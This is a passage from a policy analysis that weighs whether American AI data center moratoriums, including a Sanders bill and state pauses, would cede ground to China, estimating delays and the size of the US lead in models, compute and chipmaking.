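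This plan works best against countries other than China. MIRI argues that if the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies, outsiders would find it nearly impossible to make the best chips. If China stayed out, the coalition would face a country that is trying to reproduce every step of the supply chain. Control over chips could help the American and Chinese governments enforce an agreement on everyone else, but MIRI says much less about how it would bring China into the agreement. Elmore argues in *Pause World* that an agreement between only the United States and China would still be valuable, because it would remove much of the competitive pressure to build recklessly.

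### Whether there is a race to lose

The environmental group Food & Water Watch argues in *The Real “AI Race” Isn’t With China* (2026) that the United States and China are in different races. It says American companies are pursuing artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people at most mental work, while Chinese developers mainly want to put AI in products and robots. The group says robots need less compute, so it concludes that the United States needs giant data centers only because Silicon Valley companies are racing each other.

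The group weakens its own case by adding that China can develop language models almost as quickly as American companies without making general intelligence its main aim. If that is true, a long American halt could put China ahead without any change in its aims. Military planners who worry about what Chinese models could do in a war won't be reassured that the models were developed for use in factories.

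Rendall and colleagues make the claim more carefully. They think it is far from clear that China is racing to superintelligence, because they see neither the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race nor public behavior that suggests China is racing. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the rhetoric of the AI race and attributes the story of a race almost entirely to people and organizations associated with the United States. The US government hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race could persuade China to start one.

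If they are right, American restraint could keep a race from starting even if China never signed an agreement. But it would also be harder to tell what China was supposed to do in return, because a government that isn't racing to superintelligence has little to stop doing, apart from building data centers it wants for its factories.

Rendall and colleagues do not recommend a moratorium. They expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run, so they would rather guide AI's development than try to cap its capabilities. They want the United States to do safety research and share the results, as it once shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The United States would also be going first by doing this, and it would give up much less than if it left data centers unbuilt.

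### Sanders's answer on China

Burgum called a moratorium "a complete capitulation" to China, and Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, said it would be "idiocy" and would let China move faster, according to The Washington Times (2026). Sanders replied that the Chinese are worried about AI too, and that American leaders should negotiate joint limits with China's leaders.

On April 29, 2026, Sanders held a discussion of about 75 minutes at the Capitol to make that case, as Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reports. Krueger and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark joined him, along with two Chinese experts who spoke by video: Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chairs a national expert committee on AI governance.

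Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* includes a transcript of the discussion. Tegmark thought the risk that unregulated AI would end civilization was probably a lot higher than 20 percent, and Krueger put the risk above 50 percent if nobody acts. Zeng said nobody yet had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe, and that perfect safety might be mathematically impossible. Xue called the story of a US–China race inaccurate. He thought cooperation had been weak because the risks are uncertain, governments move more slowly than the technology, and the two countries are rivals. He suggested the two countries start with safety standards and technical protocols.

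The discussion is good evidence that some prominent Chinese experts take loss of control seriously, but weak evidence that China would halt anything. When Sanders asked what China was doing about the risks, Xue said it tries to balance safety with innovation by avoiding heavy punishment unless there is a clear danger to the public, and that this had supported its progress in AI. China would give up very little by agreeing on a safety standard, compared with leaving chips uninstalled.

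Treasury Secretary Bessent responded that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Sanders told reporters that if Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones (Semafor, *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI*, 2026). He was pleased that AI safety seemed to be on the agenda for the two presidents' next summit, according to Responsible Statecraft. The White House has since set up a hotline with China for AI incidents. The hotline supports Sanders's view that the two governments can talk about AI, but they set it up without an American moratorium.

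### What the Moratorium Act would do

The negotiations Sanders describes do not appear in his bill. The U.S. Senate text of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* covers sites above 20 megawatts that have high-powered racks or cool their hardware with liquid. It also covers sites of any size where companies develop or run AI models "at scale", a term the bill doesn't define.

Twenty megawatts is tiny beside the largest projects, but it is enough for serious AI work. If each chip drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, the site could hold about 14,000 of them. At 400 trillion operations a second each, they would reach PauseAI's limit of 10²⁵ operations in about three weeks. A much higher power threshold would allow training runs that PauseAI wants to stop.

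The halt would cover upgrades as well as new buildings, and it would stop work already under way. The bill counts equipment such as server racks as part of a data center, so a company that replaced its old chips with better ones might be breaking the law. If so, the bill would be much stricter than a freeze on new buildings, because companies also add compute by putting newer chips into existing sites.

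The halt could end only after Congress passed laws that met all the bill's demands. Besides the product reviews, community veto and labor rules, the demands include sharing the wealth AI companies generate and ensuring that new data centers do not worsen climate change. One of the laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly. These conditions all concern American law, so the halt would continue whether China signed a treaty and closed its largest data centers or doubled its construction.

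The bill's findings cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Amodei as supporters of a pause or slowdown if others do the same, so it is odd that the sponsors left that condition out of the halt. Without it, China would benefit from American restraint whether or not it held back too. The sponsors could answer that Congress would be free to watch China and repeal the law, but repeal would normally need both chambers and the president's signature, and nothing China did could trigger it automatically.

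The bill puts direct pressure on other countries only through Section 4, the export ban. From the day the bill became law, the Commerce Department would have to block exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and storage for use in AI data centers, or for training or running AI at scale. The ban would apply to every country without laws comparable to those that would end the American halt. It would also cover shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a country. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) says this will "stop a global race" to build AI that destroys jobs or the planet.

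Section 4 answers part of the race objection. A company that lost a site in Virginia could not simply ship its American chips to Malaysia, and China could not buy the chips that American data centers no longer needed. But when the ban began, Britain, Japan and South Korea would lose access to American AI hardware until they adopted protections that Congress itself had not passed, including rules on union labor and a community veto. The bill exempts no allies, not even Taiwan and the Netherlands, which MIRI considers key members of any coalition because of their place in the chip supply chain. Governments that the United States had just cut off would have less reason to help it enforce controls on China.

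China could in principle qualify for American chips without slowing down. Section 4 requires a country to have comparable laws in effect, but not to halt construction or admit inspectors. The bill's inspection powers concern the American moratorium. If China passed the right laws before Congress did, it could import chips that American companies were not allowed to install in new data centers at home. This is unlikely, because the Commerce Department would probably refuse to call the laws comparable. Still, pause advocates need chip exports to depend on restraint, and the bill makes them depend only on legislation.

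In *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Add Up*, a statement for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Omaar objects that a bill about AI safety would focus on testing models and making companies more transparent. That is slightly unfair, since the moratorium bill does require a federal review before release. A bill meant to produce reciprocal limits would need other changes. It could halt construction for six months and extend the halt only if China accepted a limit that inspectors could check. It could also exempt allies while they negotiated, and offer chips to countries that joined.

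### When going first pays

Suppose that mutual restraint is worth R to the United States, mutual racing is worth P, and restraint alone is worth S. Suppose also that China never stops first, so that if the United States races, both countries race. If the chance that China follows an American halt is p, then going first is worth pR + (1 − p)S on average. That is better than racing when

p > (P − S) / (R − S).

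If mutual limits are worth 10 to the United States (R), mutual racing is worth 4 (P), and limiting itself alone is worth 0 (S), going first is the better choice only if China's chance of following exceeds 40 percent. If mutual racing is worth only 1, the chance has to exceed 10 percent. Two people could agree that China has a 25 percent chance of following and still disagree about whether to go first, because one of them thinks racing is much more dangerous.

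The chance of losing control could explain that difference. Suppose loss of control is worth 0 and a race that ends without it is worth 5. Someone who thinks a race has a 20 percent chance of ending in loss of control would value racing at 4, and someone who thinks the chance is 80 percent would value it at 1.

Setting S at 0 assumes that a Chinese lead would be as bad as losing control. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials might reason this way, as in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Most people would probably rather live under a Chinese lead than die. But Chinese developers could lose control too, which lowers the value of the United States holding back alone. The last column of the table assumes that a Chinese lead is worth 2 if China keeps control of its systems, and that China is as likely to lose control as the two countries would be in a race.

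| Chance of loss of control | Value of mutual racing | Chance of China following needed if restraint alone is worth 0 | Chance needed if a controlled Chinese lead is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 40% | 29% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 25% | 17% |
| 80% | 1 | 10% | 6% |

With these invented values, moving from the top row to the bottom cuts the required chance by at least three quarters, while taking a more favorable view of a Chinese lead cuts it by about a third. An objector and a pause advocate who argue only about Beijing's intentions may therefore be missing their main disagreement.

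If leads in AI don't last, the United States might also lose less by limiting itself alone than objectors fear. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, disputes the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the race. Abiri says this belief assumes that leads last, rules slow companies down, and speed makes a country safer. Against these assumptions, Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months, that some companies find clear rules helpful, and that unregulated AI would make cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control more likely.

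Only some of this applies to data centers, because Abiri defends regulation, not a halt to construction. If leads disappear quickly, China might soon lose any advantage it gained during an American pause, provided that American companies could resume at full speed. They couldn't do so after a long construction halt, because new sites take years to build. Evidence that good rules barely slow companies down also can't support a moratorium meant to slow them down.

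The rule also leaves out the option Krueger and most other pause advocates prefer, which is to offer to stop if China does. If China refuses, both countries keep racing, and the United States has lost nothing by asking. So halting first has to do better than the offer, as well as better than racing. Suppose the offer has a 20 percent chance of success. If racing is worth 4 and restraint alone is worth 0, the chance that China follows an American halt would have to exceed 52 percent instead of 40. If racing is worth 1, it would have to exceed 28 percent instead of 10.

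Pause advocates can reply that China would dismiss an offer from a country that was still building as fast as it could. If the offer has no chance of success, the original thresholds apply again. Past cases of states restraining their weapons programs can help show how much a first move adds, but the answer also depends on China's likely response to American limits. If China might stop first, waiting becomes more attractive.

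A short halt is easier to justify than a long one. Suppose the United States stopped for six months, resumed if China had not followed, and was set back so little that restraint alone was worth 3.5. Even someone who valued racing at 4 would then prefer the halt if the chance that China would follow was at least 8 percent. The Moratorium Act has no end date and no condition that China could meet, so restraint alone would be worth less the longer it lasted.

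## How much data center limits would slow American AI

When New York paused permits for large data centers in July 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the decision "backwards" and John Fetterman, a Democratic senator from Pennsylvania, warned that "China wins" (Bennett, 2026, *New York's AI data center pause sparks warnings*). *New York Data Center Moratorium is Bad for the State and America*, from the think tank R Street Institute, described the pause as a setback for the whole country in its competition with China.

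If the objection is right, the setback to American AI should be measurable in time. Its length depends on how much compute American developers lose and how fast their compute is growing.

### From lost chips to lost time

The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total computing power of all AI chips will eventually grow that fast too. Epoch's figure covers the world, but it is a reasonable guess for the United States.

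Say American developers start a year with 1 unit of compute and would normally end it with 2.5. A limit that costs them 5 percent of the year's additions takes away 0.075 units, so they end with 2.425. Without the limit, they would have reached 2.425 about 12 days earlier:

delay = ln(2.5 / 2.425) / ln(2.5) ≈ 0.033 years ≈ 12 days.

A developer 12 days behind in compute is less than 12 days behind in capability, because models also improve through better algorithms and data. Scott Alexander estimates that a tenfold compute advantage is worth a lead of one to two years, which implies that a year of compute growth at this rate is worth about 5 to 10 months. The last column of the table uses that conversion.

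| Share of one year's new compute lost | Delay in compute at the end of the year | Delay in capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6 hours | 2 to 5 hours |
| 1% | 2.4 days | 1 to 2 days |
| 5% | 12 days | 5 to 10 days |
| 20% | 7 weeks | 3 to 6 weeks |
| 50% | nearly 5 months | 2 to 4 months |
| 100% | 12 months | 5 to 10 months |

These delays also shrink over time. If developers add as many chips the following year as they had planned, the missing 0.075 units become a smaller share of a larger stock, and the 12-day delay falls to about 5 days. If they eventually install the missing chips, the gap closes completely.

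### What local refusals have stopped

Those who track local opposition find that it stops far more data center projects than it did two years ago. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports that the data service Heatmap Pro counted two cancellations in 2023, six in 2024 and at least 25 in 2025. Those 25 projects would have drawn at least 4.7 gigawatts.

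Counts for 2026 depend on what each tracker includes. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* lists at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed that quarter. They blocked or delayed 45 more, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter. That was fewer, but still more than half of the large developments Data Center Watch began tracking in that period, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

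Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, counted 16 data center projects that community opposition stopped in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier, according to *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026). The count excludes projects that were only delayed. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and blocked four more with zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five, and the 16 together represented about $64 billion of planned investment, according to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026).

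Dollar figures are a poor measure of compute, and developers often don't disclose how much power a project would use. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026) studied 46 AI projects that opponents had stopped or stalled between January 2024 and May 2026. Only 15 had a published capacity, and those 15 totaled 8.2 gigawatts.

S&P Global expects American data centers to draw 82.3 gigawatts in 2026, about 18 gigawatts (28 percent) more than in 2025. The 4.7 gigawatts canceled in 2025 would be about a quarter of that growth. If developers had really lost a quarter of a year's new compute, they would be about two months behind.

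They have lost much less than that, because most of the refused projects weren't going to open within the year and some would never have opened. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) make this case for the research firm SemiAnalysis in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. They say a data center can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery, and that most cancellations hit projects that still lacked permits, tenants or a grid connection. In Texas, companies had asked to connect more than 410 gigawatts of large loads by April, nearly five times the most electricity the state has ever used at once. The firm thinks 311 gigawatts of that is for data centers that exist only on paper.

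Between about December and June, SemiAnalysis's forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 changed by about 1 percent for the data centers that the largest cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5 percent for buildings that other companies lease out. Even if the whole revision was downward and caused by local opposition, American compute would be only about 4 to 20 days behind. SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to investors, so it has a commercial reason to belittle free ones. But it checks satellite images and permit filings, which are better evidence of what companies are building than press releases.

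The article replied to reports that half of the capacity due in 2026 would be late or canceled. Those reports relied on data from the research firm Sightline Climate, whose figures showed mostly delays. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), more than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 had been late, but in February Sightline was tracking only nine canceled projects.

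Other data show that the industry is still growing quickly. Data Center Frontier's *CBRE*, which covers a report by the real estate firm CBRE, puts construction in the main North American markets at a record 7.5 gigawatts in the first half of 2026, up 25 percent in a year. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* found the same trend in October. But in the CBRE figures, only 1.4 percent of existing capacity was vacant and tenants had already leased 80 percent of what was under construction, so a company that loses a building can't easily rent another one nearby.

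The bigger problem with using 2026 capacity as evidence is that this year's refusals will mostly affect later years. In *The Great AI Trade + Blue Wave Mash-Up*, Rike and Buchanan (2026) expect a huge amount of capacity to open in 2027 whatever voters do, but think construction for 2028 and beyond is uncertain.

One example is the Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, a planned 22-million-square-foot complex that its promoters once billed as the largest data center development in the world. Landowners first proposed it to the county board in late 2020. The developer QTS gave up in July 2026, after a court voided the rezonings in a dispute over public notice, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026). The opposition did not reduce the country's compute in 2026, because the site had nothing to switch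 on. It may reduce compute substantially in the 2030s, unless the developers build somewhere else.

### How many projects move

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many refused projects developers later built in another county or state. This is the most important missing number in the debate. If developers built four out of five elsewhere without losing time, a 12-day loss would shrink to about two and a half days.

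There is good evidence that projects move elsewhere, but no good evidence of how many do. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that large companies keep land in several places, and that developers who expect to lose a vote often withdraw quietly, then go to a friendlier jurisdiction or file a modified plan. Google withdrew a project in Indiana minutes before the deciding vote, which allowed it to apply again after three months instead of the year it would have had to wait after a denial.

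Gutierrez found that developers had withdrawn and revised only three of 46 projects. That is probably an undercount of the projects that survived in some form. Google hid behind a shell company in Indiana for almost six months, and if another developer did the same while moving a project to the next county, it might not be counted as the same project.

Some local governments have made moving harder for developers. In Pittsylvania County, Virginia, the board refused to let the developer Balico withdraw its application and then voted it down, so that Balico couldn't simply resubmit it. But a board can only do this within its own borders. In January 2026, xAI announced a $20 billion data center in Mississippi, just across the state line from Memphis, where neighbors had fought its Colossus site. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* cites the Mississippi project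 in its case for a national halt.

Moving a project also costs money. In *Power, Politics, and the Changing Geography of America's Data Centers*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Jamison (2026) expects the November elections to push developers to worse locations where they wait longer for electricity. If this raised the cost of all new compute by 10 percent and companies' budgets stayed the same, they would add 9 percent less compute and end the year about three weeks behind. So opposition could slow developers more by raising the cost of every project than by stopping a few.

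Opposition can also delay a project without stopping it. Oracle and the developer STACK Infrastructure planned a campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, with its own gas-fired power. State regulators ordered a hearing after receiving about 7,155 comments, the State Land Office refused to let the gas pipeline cross its land, and federal regulators opened a full review of the route. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the site in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect it in 2029.

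The pipeline was to carry enough gas for at least 2 gigawatts, more than the 1.7 gigawatts that the cloud company CoreWeave expects to have running across all its sites by the end of 2026. Losing 2 gigawatts from a year's growth of 18 gigawatts would put the country up to four weeks behind if the chips meant for the campus sat unused. Oracle will presumably find room for many of them elsewhere, and opponents were only one cause of the delay. Still, one campus of this size matters more than dozens of rezoning votes over projects with no tenant.

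### New York's pause and Narayanan's estimate

New York's order bars the state for up to one year from issuing environmental permits for data centers that use at least 50 megawatts, according to Brookings. Ars Technica's *New York bans data center construction for a year, rattling AI industry* (2026) reports that officials want to use the time to write "consistent standards" for data centers. Existing data centers keep running, and a developer could still build a 49-megawatt site, enough to power about 35,000 AI chips at 1.4 kilowatts each.

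The amount of capacity waiting for approval makes a pause like this look more damaging than it is. Suppose developers had asked to connect 12 gigawatts in New York, about two-thirds of the growth in national demand that S&P Global expects for 2026. If New York's requests were as speculative as those in Texas, developers would have built only about 3 gigawatts, spread over three or four years. The loss in a single year would be a little under 1 gigawatt, or 5 percent of national growth. This is the same loss as in the worked example, and it would put American compute 12 days behind if nobody ever built the missing sites in New York or anywhere else.

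Andy Masley, a writer who worries about the risks of advanced AI, cites a much lower estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who says a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. The only assumption Masley mentions is that nobody builds the blocked data centers elsewhere. He calls this unrealistic, so he thinks the true delay would be even shorter.

The 12-day figure is 30 to 60 times larger, even though it rests on the same assumption about rebuilding. Part of the difference must come from the state's share of new compute. In the calculation above, a compute delay of 5 to 10 hours corresponds to a state that would have provided only 0.1 to 0.2 percent of the year's new compute. Losing an average state's share, 2 percent, would cause a delay of about 5 days. Narayanan's figure therefore fits Virginia or Texas less well than it fits a state like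 Maine, where SemiAnalysis found less than 5 megawatts planned when the legislature passed its ban.

The two figures also measure different delays. The 12 days are the delay in compute when the gap is widest, assuming that the lost sites would all have opened during the year. But a one-year pause mostly affects buildings that would have opened years later. Narayanan's hours are a delay in AI progress, which depends on algorithms as well as chips. Adjusting for all these differences could reduce the estimate from days to hours, even for a fairly large state. Which figure is right makes little difference to the race objection, since a state ban would cause a delay of somewhere between a few hours and a couple of weeks.

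Several states acting together could slow American AI more than one state alone, especially if they included the states where developers usually take projects refused elsewhere. Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* argues that pauses hardly mattered while they stayed in Democratic states, because the industry could build in places like Texas. Then Texas stopped approving grid connections too. If Texas would have hosted a fifth of the country's new compute, losing all of that share for a year would put American developers seven weeks behind.

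The actual Texas pause is much milder than that. It may last only a few months, and most of the projects it affects are years from opening. It might even help serious projects if the state's audit clears speculative requests ahead of them in the queue. Other states are still competing for the industry. Pennsylvania's governor has offered faster permits and tax incentives to developers who meet his standards, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026), although 74 percent of the state's voters polled in July opposed an AI data center in their community.

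### A national halt

A national halt could delay American AI by months. If American developers added no compute for a year, they would end it a year behind where they would otherwise have been in compute and about 5 to 10 months behind in capability.

The delay would depend on what the law stopped. Existing data centers would keep running under any of the proposals. If Congress only stopped new permits, companies could finish the gigawatts of data centers already under construction, and the halt would do little in its first year. The Moratorium Act would have an immediate effect because it would also stop projects already under way.

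Companies could also replace old chips with better ones in their existing buildings, if the law allowed it. If replacements raised total compute by 30 percent in a year, developers would fall about 8.6 months behind in compute instead of 12, and about 3 to 7 months behind in capability. That range is close to what Nat Purser and other objectors expect from a year's freeze. A second year under the same conditions would double the delay.

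Efficiency gains could shorten the delay further, since companies can work on better training methods and software without new buildings. But researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a shortage of compute would slow this work too. Efficiency could make up most of the loss only if the freeze were fairly short.

The delay would shrink further if the law let American companies rent or build data centers abroad. A sudden jump might also recover lost progress when construction resumes after a halt. However, AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* draws on several hundred graphs of technological progress and reports no closer precedent for such a jump than land speed records.

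All these estimates assume that companies would otherwise keep building at the recent pace. They may slow down after a November crash that, according to MacCarthy and Klaus, wiped out some $3 trillion in market value. A moratorium that began in a slump would ban some projects that investors had already abandoned, and people would blame it for delays it hadn't caused.

### Whether small limits are worth fighting over

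If New York's pause slows frontier AI development by a week, Chinese developers gain at most a week on American ones, and safety researchers gain at most a week to make models safer. Fetterman's warning is therefore far too strong for a state pause, and so is any claim that the pause gives the world meaningful time to prepare for dangerous AI.

Masley draws this conclusion from an AI safety perspective. He has spent much of the past year and a half correcting exaggerated claims about AI's water and energy use, and readers have asked him why he doesn't let the exaggerations stand if they might slow AI down. He answers that they probably won't. He thinks nothing short of a national moratorium with strong export controls would do much, because when one county rejects a data center, others are usually competing for it. The big AI companies spend little on countering the backlash, which he takes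 as a sign that they don't fear it much.

He also thinks the limits would restrict the wrong chips. By his estimate, frontier training happens on perhaps a dozen campuses, many of them far from neighbors who might object, and as far as he knows, no local refusal has affected any of them. Local limits would therefore make AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users while the most dangerous work continued. Voters would also see less of what the newest models can do, when he wants them to take the technology more seriously.

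This is a good point about the near term, but it is probably too simple. Companies can move chips between training and inference, and they need revenue from users to pay for the next training run, so a lasting shortage would eventually reach frontier training. The New Mexico campus may also be an exception to his claim about refusals. SemiAnalysis describes it as part of Stargate, the building program for OpenAI, and local opposition helped delay it, though nobody has said whether OpenAI would train models there.

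Masley also worries that voters may come to see a candidate who would ban data centers as tougher on AI than one who would regulate the models. A politician who supported a moratorium might then get credit for "doing something about AI", and the public would have lost interest by the time someone proposed a bill on frontier models. He is unsure about this, and there isn't much evidence either way.

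People who favor working with the local campaigns think local wins build the political force that could one day stop construction nationally, so their case doesn't depend on hours or days of delay. In *Why not take the AI fight to the ground*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the author doesn't support a data center moratorium as good policy, but would tolerate parts of one if it strengthened the opposition to AI and gave safety advocates a stake in it. The author suggests adding a clause to a county's data center ban that forbids AI companies to ship untested models there. The county probably has no such power, but the author wants people to start thinking about what an untested model is.

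Masley accepts more of this than his conclusion suggests. He says the main way he could be wrong is if the backlash leads to a national moratorium with strict export controls, which he thinks might be good policy.

Suppose a state ban would delay AI by 7.5 hours, the middle of Narayanan's range, and a year-long national halt would delay it by five months. If a campaign for the state ban raised the chance of a national halt by more than about one in 500, it would add more expected delay through politics than through lost compute. If the state ban itself delayed AI by five days, that threshold would be about one in 30. A campaign that wins a large state could plausibly raise the chance by one in 500, but a vote in one small town probably couldn't.

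The past year offers some support for the idea that local wins add up. Few people took a national moratorium seriously in October 2025, but in November 2026, 56 percent of voters in an NBC exit poll called data centers a major or crucial factor in their choice, as Rike and Buchanan report.

However, local bans may also make a national halt less likely. Once a town has banned data centers, its residents may care less about what Congress does. Any national halt before 2029 would also need either the signature of a president who supports construction or enough votes in Congress to override his veto.

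The same reasoning gives objectors a better argument than the one they used against New York. A state pause can't end the United States' lead on its own, but it might make a national halt more likely, and that could set the country back by months. Objectors who argue this must defend a prediction about American politics and show that the lead is short enough for those months to matter.

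## How large the American lead is and how fast a slowdown would use it up

American companies are ahead of Chinese ones in AI, but the size of the lead depends on the measure. The best public American models are roughly three to nine months ahead. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. Nvidia, whose chips provide most of the world's AI compute, will ship about 25 times as much computing power in 2026 as its main Chinese rival, Huawei.

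People in this debate often confuse these gaps. Halting American data center construction would narrow the compute gap first and the model gap soon after, but would do little to help China make chips.

### Model capability

Most measurements of the model gap compare closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The best closed models are American and the best open-weight ones are Chinese, so the comparison roughly measures the gap between the two countries.

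*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag as the time since a public closed model first reached its score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. It was level with Claude Fable 5.1, which came out at the start of September.

The size of the gap depends on the date one counts from. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's parameters on November 4, and it has grown by a day every day since. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since October 23, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), and counting from that date makes the gap 52 days.

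Raschka's method also looks backward, whereas the race objection concerns how long Chinese developers will need to reach today's American level. On his index, the best American score rose by roughly 14 points in the 12 weeks before September and by about 31 points in the 13 weeks after. Kimi trails by those 31 points, which his method counts as a lag of about three months. If Chinese developers improved only at the slower American pace from before September, they would need about six months to catch up.

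The gap is wider in some skills than in others. In May, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on its general index. In October, its *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months for cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reported a cybersecurity gap of four to seven months for slightly older Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

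The measured gap also depends on the type of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train toward a public test, or its questions can end up in the training data by accident, so private tests are probably a better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work. The analysis predates the latest models, but it is a reason to treat three months as a low estimate. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, puts the lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

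These comparisons cover only public models, and American labs hold stronger ones back. If an American company finished a model three months before releasing it and a Chinese company released its own at once, the true lead would be three months longer than the public one. But Chinese companies also hold back capabilities. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot deliberately weakened the model's ability to write working cyberattacks before publishing its parameters. Tests of the published model will therefore understate what Moonshot can build for cyberattacks, the skill that most worries military planners.

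Six months is a reasonable working figure for the lead, though anything from three to nine would fit the evidence.

### Compute

Researchers often measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would do the same amount of arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and Chinese production data to trace where the world's AI chips have gone since 2022. It estimates that about 72 percent of their computing power went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, or roughly seven to one. Wang gives the same ratio, while Parrack uses nine to one.

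Other estimates are similar. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's estimate of smuggling implies that China had about 2 million by the end of 2025, which would be about 12 percent of that total.

The gap in compute has lasted better than the gap in models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (spring 2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but that the United States would keep its advantage in compute. The prediction about models was wrong, or at least early, but the one about compute has held up.

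A seven-to-one advantage overstates the compute any one American lab can use, because several competing companies share the American chips and spend much of their capacity serving customers. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute when the United States could not. If China put half its chips into one project, that project would have 5 percent of the world's AI compute. An American lab would need about a fourteenth of all American chips to match it.

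Chinese companies can also benefit from chips located outside China. They have rented Nvidia chips in data centers abroad, and Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American chips and cloud services also help Chinese models spread. A new American data center can run Kimi as easily as Claude, so some of the compute that objectors want to protect will help Chinese developers find users.

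### Chipmaking

The American advantage is largest in making chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Huawei's newest chip does about half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million.

Memory is Huawei's tightest constraint. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips will use a slower kind of memory, only about 240,000 will use Chinese-made stacks, and the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled supplies. If Huawei had only Chinese-made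 stacks, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

Processors are also a problem for China because export controls prevent SMIC, its leading chip manufacturer, from buying the most advanced machines for printing circuits. SMIC fits about half as many transistors into a square millimeter as TSMC does for Nvidia, and Epoch expects that ratio to last through 2030.

Huawei makes up for some of this by wiring more chips together. It plans to ship systems of 8,192 chips this year, while Nvidia's standard rack connects 72. But distant chips in such a large system share crowded links, and Huawei hasn't published figures showing how well the whole system performs.

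Epoch also tried assumptions that favor China. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied, it would produce about 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia that year. If Chinese factories expanded their production of this memory 18-fold by the end of 2030, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, at most 18 percent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

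### What holds China back

Chinese developers lack chips much more than they lack electricity or building permits. In 2024, data centers of all kinds used about 140 terawatt-hours of electricity in China and 184 to 231 in the United States, according to ARI's *The Weakest Link*. Chinese data centers therefore used at least three-fifths as much electricity as American ones, while China had only about a seventh of the AI compute.

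A Huawei site in Inner Mongolia illustrates the shortage. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site draws 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion, but has the computing power of only 81,000 H100s, about 7 percent of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch expects the site's power draw to double by early 2028 and its compute to grow by about three-quarters.

The United States has nearly the opposite problem, because its developers can get chips but have trouble finding somewhere to put them. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the American lead fragile because grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition increasingly limit construction. Data center limits would make this problem worse, which is the best reason for people who raise the race objection to worry about them in particular.

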